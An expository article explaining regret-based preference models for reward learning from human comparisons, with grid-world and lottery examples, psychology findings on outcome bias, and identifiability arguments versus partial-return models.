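# Regret-based preference models: comparisons read as judgments of decision quality

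## Comparisons of behavior clips and the quantities used to score them

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a person will choose one thing over another. Researchers use such models in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They show a person two short clips of an agent's behavior, ask which is better, and then look for a reward function that would make the person's answers likely. The reward function they find depends on what they assume the person was comparing. They usually assume that people favor the clip in which the agent collected more reward. Regret-based preference models instead assume that people favor the clip in which the agent's decisions fell less far short of the best decisions available.

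Comparisons are attractive because rewards are hard to write down, while people can often recognize good behavior that they could not program or perform themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version often leads to behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task is sometimes no easier, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one.

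### A task with a hidden reward

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. Those probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$. One step from $s$ through $a$ to $s'$ is a *transition*, and a *reward function* $r(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to it. In preference learning, the learner doesn't know the reward function and must infer it from the person's answers alone.

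The example is a grid with three rows, six columns and a goal in the bottom right corner. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. Every move has a reward of −1, including a move into the outer wall, which leaves the agent where it was. The task ends when the agent reaches the goal, and there is no reward after that.

The *return* is the total reward from some moment until the task ends, so an agent three cells from the goal that walks straight there has a return of −3. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can shrink later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and with $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts. The grid example uses $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

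A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Two functions measure how well a policy does, where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The first is the return to expect from state $s$ under the policy. The second is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. There may be several (in much of the grid, going right first and going down first are equally good), but they all share the same value functions, which carry a star: $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The *optimal advantage* is the difference between them,

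$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The optimal advantage of an action measures how much expected return the action loses compared with optimal behavior. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

In the grid, $V^*$ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Suppose the agent stands in the bottom row, three cells to the left of the goal, so $V^* = -3$. Its four moves compare as follows.

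| Move | Reward | Steps to goal afterwards | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Down (into the wall) | −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Left | −1 | 4 | −5 | −2 |
| Up | −1 | 4 | −5 | −2 |

All four moves have the same reward, but their advantages differ because $A^*$ also accounts for later steps. Bumping into the wall wastes one step, while moving left wastes two, the move itself and the step needed to undo it. If moves could go wrong by chance, $Q^*$ would average over the possible next states, so the advantage would measure the quality of the choice regardless of which state followed.

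### From a comparison to a reward function

A person compares two *segments*, which are short stretches of behavior. A segment $\sigma$ with $|\sigma|$ transitions consists of $|\sigma|$ actions and the $|\sigma|+1$ states around them, and it contains no reward information. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, on Atari games and simulated robots, the segments were video clips one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. Each remaining comparison is a triple $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)$, where $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The clips generally began from different states, which, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge,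 makes the answers harder to interpret.

People are not perfectly consistent, so a preference model deals in probabilities. Give each segment a score $f(\sigma)$, and let the chance of choosing a segment grow exponentially with its score:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}} = \text{logistic}\big(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)\big).$$

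The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Names for this rule include the Bradley-Terry model, the Boltzmann distribution and the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Elo ratings in chess use a version of it to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

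The rule does not settle what the score should be. Christiano and colleagues used the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

They left out discounting, which assumes that the person does not care when things happen in the clip. This has been the usual choice since. Lee and colleagues adopted the same formula in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call it the dominant model and cite the work behind ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow among the examples of its use.

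For example, two clips from the grid might each contain three transitions. In the first, the agent starts two cells from the goal, reaches it in two moves and then stays there with no further penalty, for a partial return of −2. In the second, it makes three moves without reaching the goal, for a partial return of −3. The difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. If the penalty for each move were 2 instead of 1, the difference would be 2 and the probability 0.88. The scale of the rewards therefore also determines how consistent the person's choices are in the model, so many papers omit the separate "temperature" parameter that would otherwise control the randomness.

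To learn a reward function $\hat r$ from a dataset $D$ of comparisons, the learner minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu) \in D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big].$$

If the person picks the first clip in the example, the comparison adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. Picking the second adds 1.31, and a tie adds 0.81. A useful baseline is 0.69, the loss per comparison for a model that always predicts 0.5. Minimizing the loss means finding the reward function under which the recorded answers were most likely.

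Christiano and colleagues made one change to the choice rule. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They then trained their agent on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the person compared new clips of its behavior and the reward was refit with those answers included.

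### Other meanings of regret

A regret-based model keeps the choice rule and the loss but scores a segment by the optimal advantages of its actions instead of their rewards. "Regret" already had two other technical meanings, and both can confuse readers here.

In economics and psychology, regret is an emotion. The regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, and that David Bell developed the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, concerns people who learn that another option would have turned out better for them. Bell's decision maker may give up some money to avoid regret. This kind of regret depends on the outcome. Someone who takes a very favorable bet and loses may regret it, but the optimal advantage of taking the bet is zero because it was the best choice at the time. In the regret-based preference model, nobody has to feel regret, since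 the person comparing the clips made none of the decisions in them.

In online learning, regret measures the performance of an algorithm that chooses an action in each of many rounds. The algorithm's cumulative regret is the reward that the best single action would have earned over all the rounds, minus the reward the algorithm earned. Theorists try to show that this total grows slowly. The regret of a segment measures the decisions in one clip, not how fast an algorithm learns. Its benchmark is the best action in each state that the clip passes through, which can change from one step to the next.

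### Earlier readings of human feedback

The idea that human feedback grades decisions is older than the regret model. Its best-known expression is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for trainers who praise or scold an agent as it acts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH and proposed that such feedback resembles an advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, which need not be optimal.

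An action's advantage relative to the learner's current policy can differ in sign from its optimal advantage. Suppose a junction has three routes to a goal, of 3, 5 and 7 steps, with a reward of −1 per step. For a learner that currently takes the 7-step route, switching to the 5-step route has an advantage of +2. For a learner that currently takes the 3-step route, the same switch has an advantage of −2. The optimal advantage is −2 in both cases. A trainer whose feedback followed the optimal advantage could never praise anything, because an action's optimal advantage is never above zero.

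MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge behavior relative to the learner's habits. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and to rate each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two runs, then passably in the third run for everyone. Ratings of the first step of the third run averaged 9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after passable behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the others. Workers mildly approved of the same step when it was an improvement and disapproved otherwise, which a fixed standard of optimal behavior cannot explain. However, they gave these ratings while teaching, and a person who compares two finished clips may not have a learner's progress in mind.

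COACH is therefore only a loose precursor. It also treats feedback as being about decision quality, but it takes ratings of single actions rather than comparisons of segments, uses a different benchmark, and adjusts the policy directly without inferring a reward function. Its guarantees also needed correction. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the trainer gives advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that provably converges.

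Two other lines of work each come closer to regret in one respect. In TAMER, introduced by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009, the agent picks whichever action it predicts the trainer will rate highest. MacGlashan and colleagues note that one can read TAMER's feedback as samples of $Q^*$. Within any one state, $Q^*$ ranks the actions exactly as $A^*$ does. Wilson and colleagues (2012), by contrast, used comparisons of segments. According to Christiano and colleagues, their method took the reward to be the distance from an unknown target policy, so a clip did better the more closely it followed the target. This resembles regret, but a distance between policies doesn't measure how much return is lost by departing from the target. Wilson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated answers.

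In the talk slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox cites another precedent for the regret model: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Researchers in that field often assume that a demonstrator is noisily optimal, choosing actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with $Q^*$. The regret model applies much the same assumption to people judging behavior.

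The model comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The paper opens with a pair of clips from a grid where each step has a reward of −1. In the equivalent example on the grid above, the agent starts three cells from the goal and takes two steps right in one clip and two steps left in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The optimal advantages sum to 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second, so the regret-based model favors the first, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would too.

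## The regret model: scoring each decision by its optimal advantage

Partial return can't separate the two grid clips because it ignores where the agent ends up. After two steps right the agent is one cell from the goal, and after two steps left it is five cells away. The optimal value function $V^*$ captures that difference, so Knox and colleagues include it in the score. They first define the score for tasks in which an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and then correct it for the effect of random transitions.

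### Regret without chance

Suppose the agent is in state $s_t$, takes an action, receives the reward $r_t$ and lands in $s_{t+1}$. Before the move, the best return it could hope for was $V^*(s_t)$. After the move, the best total still within reach is the reward it just received plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The *deterministic regret* of the transition is the drop from the one to the other:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma_t) = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

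An optimal action causes no drop. A step left from three cells away causes a drop of −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2, which is the negative of that move's optimal advantage.

The deterministic regret of a segment is the sum over its transitions. For a segment with two transitions, the sum is

$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big] = V^*(s_0) - (r_0 + r_1) - V^*(s_2).$$

The middle value $V^*(s_1)$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, which leaves

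$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r_t + V^*(s_{|\sigma|})\right).$$

Only the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state remain. In the grid, the two steps to the right have a deterministic regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the two steps to the left have a deterministic regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4.

The formula can be read fairly naturally as an "opportunity cost", which is how Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explained it to participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The participants watched a delivery vehicle that earned and spent money. The opportunity cost of a route was the most money the vehicle could have made from the start, minus the most it could still make given the route so far.

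Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders, as in an example from Knox and colleagues about a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts in a safe position and heads for the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash, so the car has lost no reward. In the other, a crash is already likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape and loses a little reward. This second clip has the lower partial return, so the partial return model favors the one in which the car is about to crash.

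Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −1 and safe driving 0. The car that heads for the wall has a start value of 0, collects no reward on the way and has an end value of −100, so its regret is 100. The car that escapes has a start value of −1, because a scrape was the best it could manage. It collects −1 and has an end value of 0, so its regret is 0.

The start value matters because clips often begin in different situations. Knox and colleagues also considered a score without the start value, which adds only the partial return and the end value, because they found it plausible that people ignore where a clip began. In one clip on the grid, the agent starts five cells from the goal and takes two steps right. In another, it starts three cells away, steps left and then steps right again. Both clips have a partial return of −2 and end three cells from the goal, so the score without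 a start value is −5 for each. Their regrets are 0 and 2, because the agent wasted moves only in the second clip.

### Correcting for chance

When transitions involve chance, deterministic regret reflects luck as well as the quality of the choice. An optimal action can lead to a bad state by chance, giving it positive deterministic regret even though no better choice existed. A poor action that leads to a good state by chance can have lower deterministic regret than an optimal one.

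Knox and colleagues remove the luck explicitly. The return that the agent could expect from its action, before knowing the next state, was $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. Once it has landed in $s_{t+1}$, the best available total is $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The difference,

$$\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t,a_t),$$

is the effect of chance on that transition. It is positive after good luck and negative after bad luck. Adding it to the deterministic regret gives

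$$\text{regret}(\sigma_t) = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] + \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The two bracketed terms cancel, and what remains is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$. The regret of a segment is therefore

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

This is *full regret*. Unlike the deterministic version, it is zero if every action in the segment is optimal and positive if any action is not, whatever happened by chance. However, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the start and end values are not enough, and a learner has to know how good each action was at each step.

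The two versions are equal on average, because $Q^*$ is the average of $r + V^*$ over the possible next states, so the luck term averages to zero for any given state and action. They can still differ greatly in a single clip.

### From regret to a probability

The regret model puts this score into the logistic choice rule. Lower regret is better, so the order of the two segments flips:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t A^*(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t A^*(\sigma_{2,t})\right),$$

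where $A^*(\sigma_{1,t})$ is short for the optimal advantage of the action at step $t$ of segment $\sigma_1$.

For the grid clips, the difference in regret is 4 and logistic(4) is about 0.98, so the regret model gives a 98% chance that the person chooses the clip that moves toward the goal. The partial return model gives 50%. If the person chose the clip that moves away, that answer would add about 4.02 to the loss under the regret model and 0.69 under partial return.

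With a discount factor $\gamma$, the regret at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The value functions inside $A^*$ use the same discount factor. The deterministic version still collapses to three terms, with the end value shrunk by the length of the segment:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{|\sigma|}V^*(s_{|\sigma|})\right).$$

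With $\gamma = 0.9$, the regret of the two steps to the left falls from 4 to about 2.51, and the probability for the better clip falls from 0.98 to 0.92. With $\gamma = 0$, every move in the grid is equally good, because each gives a reward of $-1$ and later rewards don't count. Both clips then have zero regret, so the probability is 0.5.

Knox and colleagues suspect that a learner should use the same discount factor the person applied while comparing clips, but nobody can observe that factor. Psychologists and economists have also found that people generally don't discount by a constant factor per step. Knox and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt any fixed discount below 1 when inferring rewards, though they call their advice speculative.

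### A lottery with one decision

Knox and colleagues describe a single-choice task that shows the difference between full and deterministic regret. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, while the risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The task ends after either action.

The risky action is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.5 on average, and the safe one is worth 0. The risky action is therefore optimal, so the start state has a value of 0.5. Three clips are possible.

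| Clip | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, wins | 11 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Full regret is the same for the risky action whether it wins or loses. A model based on it therefore gives the risky clip a 62% probability of being chosen over the safe clip in both cases, and gives a win a 50% probability of being chosen over a loss. Deterministic regret is −10.5 for the win and 10.5 for the loss, so a model based on it predicts that people will almost certainly choose the win over the safe clip and the safe clip over the loss. The win's deterministic regret is negative because the agent did better than the best it could have expected, which is only possible when outcomes are random. The two values average to 0, the full regret of the action.

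Full regret scores the decision itself, while deterministic regret scores its outcome. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would be worth −0.5 on average and the safe action would be optimal, so full regret would favor the safe clip over both risky ones. Deterministic regret and partial return would still rank the three clips as before, which limits what comparisons of outcomes can reveal about optimal behavior.

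Knox and colleagues remark that deterministic regret still seems to suit people who judge clips by their observed outcomes, since it includes good and bad luck but, unlike partial return, also counts the value of the start and end states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate preference model, reversing its sign and calling the score the "change in expected return". In tasks without chance, this model and the regret model are the same, so evidence for one is equally evidence for the other.

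### When regret and partial return agree

There is a special case in which the regret model makes the same predictions as partial return. It requires that the transitions involve no chance, that both segments start in the same state, and that both end in terminal states, where the task is over. Terminal states have a value of zero, so the end values vanish. The start values are equal, so they cancel in the subtraction:

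$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r.$$

For instance, suppose the agent starts three cells from the goal in both clips. It walks straight there in one, for a return of −3, and makes a detour in the other, arriving after five moves for a return of −5. The regrets are 0 and 2, and both models give the direct route a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

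The lottery clips meet two of these conditions, because they share a start state and the task ends after one action. The differences between the clips are therefore 11, 10 and 21 under both deterministic regret and partial return, so the two scores give the same probabilities. Full regret differs only because it corrects for chance.

Comparing complete attempts at a task from a fixed starting point is close to the special case. Comparing short clips from the middle of a task usually isn't, and the difference matters more in some tasks. Knox and colleagues point out that in chess or go, the reward stays constant until the game ends. Two clips of equal length from the middle of a game then have the same partial return, even if one contains a blunder that loses the game. Tasks where the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible, such as the grid, have the same problem.

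### What the model assumes about the person

The regret model keeps the logistic choice rule, which depends only on the difference between two regrets, so regrets of 0 and 4 give the same 98% probability as regrets of 20 and 24. The model therefore can't represent people finding two terrible clips harder to tell apart than a perfect one and a mediocre one, as one might expect them to. It also doesn't include a constant rate of careless answers, though researchers can add one. Christiano and colleagues fixed this rate at 10%, while Knox and colleagues also consider a variant that estimates it from the data. A 10% rate would lower the 0.98 for the grid clips to 0.93.

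The regret model does not require this particular kind of noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also check people's answers against a noiseless version, in which the person always picks the clip with less regret. They do not model other features of human judgment, such as risk aversion.

A more demanding assumption is that people can recognize optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues expect this to hold less well when the person lacks expertise. The model only requires people's answers to track the optimal advantage, so they don't have to calculate it. But they need an accurate sense of what could have happened instead, which people with false beliefs about the task may lack.

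Full information doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) includes a case in which a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give false alarms for 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%, so the test can't justify treatment. Since it also has costs and dangers, the best decision is to skip it.

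The 41 participants strongly favored testing, the suboptimal choice, even though they had all the relevant numbers. On a scale from −30 to 30, their average rating of the decision to test was 11.2 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 16.8 when she didn't. For skipping the test, the averages were −9.3 and −1.0. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that people may not fully believe such simplified medical cases, which could explain part of the result. Still, a learner that took these ratings as evidence about regret would draw the wrong conclusion about what the patient and physician wanted.

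Regret also takes more effort to work out than partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to rank clips by the best final score still possible, which gives the same ranking as regret when the clips share a start state and involve no chance. Ten others learned to rank clips by the score so far. Both groups then moved to an unfamiliar grid. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated their ability to work out the quantity they had been taught at 4.6 on average, against 6.0 in the other group, but they agreed more with the standard they had learned (6.6 against 4.8). The averages are rough because the groups were small, but they suggest that people can prefer regret as a standard and still have trouble calculating it explicitly. The researchers suspect that quick, intuitive judgments might work better.

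### Do people judge decisions or outcomes?

The regret model's remaining assumption is that people ignore luck when they judge decisions. In the lottery task, they would have to prefer the risky action to the safe one even after watching the risky action lose 10. Knox and colleagues collected their human comparisons in a task without chance, so those comparisons can't show whether people ignore luck.

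Psychologists have tested the assumption directly, and their results mostly count against it. *Outcome bias* is Baron and Hershey's name for the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even when the rater knows everything the decision maker knew. In the experiment closest to the lottery task, 40 people rated the quality of thinking behind decisions about monetary gambles, again from −30 to 30. They were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each gamble and that the decision maker had no further information.

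One man in these cases had a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Participants gave his decision to gamble an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although full regret is the same in both cases. Over the four pairs of cases that differed only in the amount won, the better result raised ratings by about 10 points.

Deterministic regret would predict the direction of this effect, but it doesn't explain all the data. In two other cases, the man took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. Participants rated his choice at 15.1 if he would have won nothing and at 9.3 if he would have won $300. His reward and the odds were the same in both cases, so partial return and both versions of regret are also the same. The difference in ratings looks more like the emotional regret of Bell, Loomes and Sugden, whose theory Baron and Hershey cite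 as the reason for testing forgone outcomes.

The ratings also favored caution. The gamble was worth $240 on average, which made it the optimal choice in dollars, but participants rated the certain $200 higher even when the gamble won. The regret model can account for this because rewards need not equal dollars. If $200 is worth more than 80% of what $300 is worth to someone, taking the $200 is optimal for them. Changing the rewards can't account for the effect of luck in the same way, because no choice of rewards makes the full regret of an action depend on what happened after it.

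Baron and Hershey considered whether participants had simply taken "quality" to mean the result. In a first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 to 3, and a successful outcome raised the average rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias too. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of people who rejected outcomes as a standard. The bias remained but was small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

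In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people online. Participants read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8% of patients, and each learned of only one outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96.

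Those 44 were a small minority. When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants gave average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of this sample, then, considered outcomes more on principle than by mistake. That is a bigger problem for the regret model than a mistake would be, because a reminder to ignore luck might not change their minds. However, the replication covers only one medical scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without an outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

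We also don't know how far these findings carry over to comparisons of clips. Participants rated one decision at a time, whereas a person who sees a win and a loss side by side may notice that the decision was the same. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each case at different points in the questionnaire. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, and 46% of the pairs received equal ratings. Aiyer and colleagues found a larger effect in a study where nobody saw both outcomes. Seeing both may therefore reduce the effect, though the difference in design makes the two results hard to compare.

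Other features of preference learning have the opposite effect. People are often asked only which clip they prefer, with no mention of decision quality, and they rarely know the odds when watching a robot or a game. Baron and Hershey stress that an outcome can be legitimate evidence when the judge knows less than the decision maker, because a bad outcome is some reason to think the action was risky. They ruled this out by stating every probability. Without that information, even someone who cared only about good decisions would sensibly let outcomes influence their answers, and anyone using the regret model would misinterpret those answers.

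Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the wording of the question in a grid with tunnels, where a vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the goal and a poor one near it, but either decision can turn out well or badly. Three groups of ten people compared pairs of paths from the same start. The first group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" The second said which path reflected better decision-making. The third chose the path they would prefer to start with, a wording meant to draw attention to the rewards collected and the vehicle's final position.

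Both special wordings moved answers slightly toward the intended model, but neither shift was statistically significant. The only significant shift was unintended. The question about which path people would prefer to start with was meant to favor outcomes, but it brought answers closer to full regret. Ten people per group are too few to settle whether wording can change what people judge. The outcome bias experiments give some reason to doubt that it can, since their participants showed the bias even when the instructions explicitly asked about the quality of thinking.

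Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest that researchers could collect both kinds of judgment on purpose. Someone asked about a lottery could then say both that winning is a better outcome than losing and that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

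## When comparisons determine the optimal behavior

Knox and colleagues prove that if people followed the regret model perfectly and answered unlimited questions, their answers would be enough to work out how the agent should behave. They also describe tasks in which, under the same conditions, answers based on partial return would not be enough. Because these results are about hypothetical people, they don't depend on which model describes real people better. Knox and colleagues call the analysis normative because it concerns the model we would want people to follow if we could choose.

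### What a model has to guarantee

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data from it would pin down its parameters. For a preference model, the parameters are the reward function and the discount factor. Knox and colleagues ask for something weaker, because different reward functions can lead to the same behavior. Doubling every reward in the grid, for example, changes no optimal policy. Their definition amounts to a test:

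1. Take any task, with a true reward function $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ that the learner doesn't know, and any segment length $n$.
2. Present every possible pair of $n$-step segments infinitely often, and draw each answer from the preference model $P$.
3. Find every combination $(\hat r, \hat\gamma)$ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss on those answers, with the same $P$ in the loss.
4. Check whether each of these combinations has exactly the same set of optimal policies as $(r, \gamma)$.

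The model is identifiable if the check succeeds for every task and every segment length. A single counterexample makes it unidentifiable, but doesn't show that it usually fails. The check also concerns only the information in the answers, so a real algorithm might still not find the minimum.

### Why regret passes

The theorem covers more than the logistic rule. It requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and that they split evenly when the regrets are equal. People who never make a mistake meet these conditions, as do people who answer at random 10% of the time.

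An *optimal segment* is one in which every action has an optimal advantage of zero. (The preprint's definition has a misprint in its indices, but the proof relies on this meaning.)

If people choose the first of two clips 98% of the time, a prediction of 98% minimizes the average loss for that pair. A prediction of 90% would raise the loss from 0.10 to 0.15. The true reward function and discount factor are among the candidates and predict the right percentage for every pair, so any other candidate that reaches the same minimum must predict the same percentages.

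These percentages rank all the segments. One segment ranks above another if people choose it more than half the time, and the two tie if people choose each equally often. By assumption, this ranking runs from least regret to most. The true and learned reward functions give the same percentages, so they give the same ranking.

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the segment is optimal. An optimal segment always exists, because the agent can start anywhere and take $n$ optimal actions. The highest-ranked segments are therefore exactly the optimal ones under both reward functions.

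That top group contains a complete list of the optimal actions in each state. If an action is optimal in some state, the group includes a segment that begins with it and continues optimally. If it isn't optimal, no segment in the group takes it in that state. A policy is optimal if it takes only actions from this list, so the two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies, which completes the proof.

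These steps are valid for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the last step also requires that the agent can't put off finishing forever without penalty. Suppose the agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait without penalty. Waiting once loses nothing, so its optimal advantage is zero, but an agent that waits forever never collects the reward. The grid meets this condition because every move carries a penalty of 1.

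Where going right first and going down first are equally good in the grid, the tie puts both in the top group, which shows that either is optimal. Someone who learned from demonstrations alone might see only an expert who always goes right first, and couldn't tell whether going down first would have been as good. Knox and colleagues mention this as a source of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, even when the demonstrations are perfect.

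### The same ranking with different best actions

Partial return can fail the test in the lottery task, which has even odds of a prize or a loss of 10. It ranks the three clips the same way for a prize of 11, when gambling is optimal, and for a prize of 9, when it isn't. If people never make mistakes, a learner could infer a prize of 9 when the true prize is 11, fit every answer perfectly and still recommend the wrong action.

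This ranking is the same for any positive prize, but the best action changes when the prize passes 10. Noiseless regret comparisons also change there, with the two risky clips going from tied for last to tied for first.

Knox and colleagues connect the failure to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes shows which outcome is better but not by how much, and a decision under risk depends on the size of the difference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also find that noiseless comparisons of outcomes aren't enough to determine optimal behavior when transitions involve chance. One solution is to ask about lotteries, such as whether an even chance of 11 or −10 is better than getting nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of such answers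 determines the reward function closely enough to determine optimal behavior.

The regret model reaches a similar result by assuming that people have already weighed the odds and both possible rewards, as when someone prefers the risky clip even after watching it lose. The formula uses this additional information, but the information has to come from the person. If people in fact judge outcomes, switching the learner to the regret model won't add it to their answers.

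Partial return can also fail when outcomes involve no chance. Suppose an agent at the start can either exit for a reward of −10 or reach the finish in two steps through a middle state. Every step other than the exit has the same reward, including a step back from the middle to the start. If that reward is −4, the two-step route totals −8 and is better than the exit. If it is −6, the route totals −12 and is worse.

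| One-step segment | Partial return, cost 4 | Partial return, cost 6 | Regret, cost 4 | Regret, cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to exit | −10 | −10 | 2 | 0 |
| Start to middle | −4 | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle to finish | −4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to start | −4 | −6 | 8 | 10 |

If people compare one-step segments without mistakes, partial return gives the same ranking whether steps have a reward of −4 or −6. The exit is the worst segment and the other three tie. Regret ranks the step toward the middle above the exit when the reward is −4, and below it when the reward is −6.

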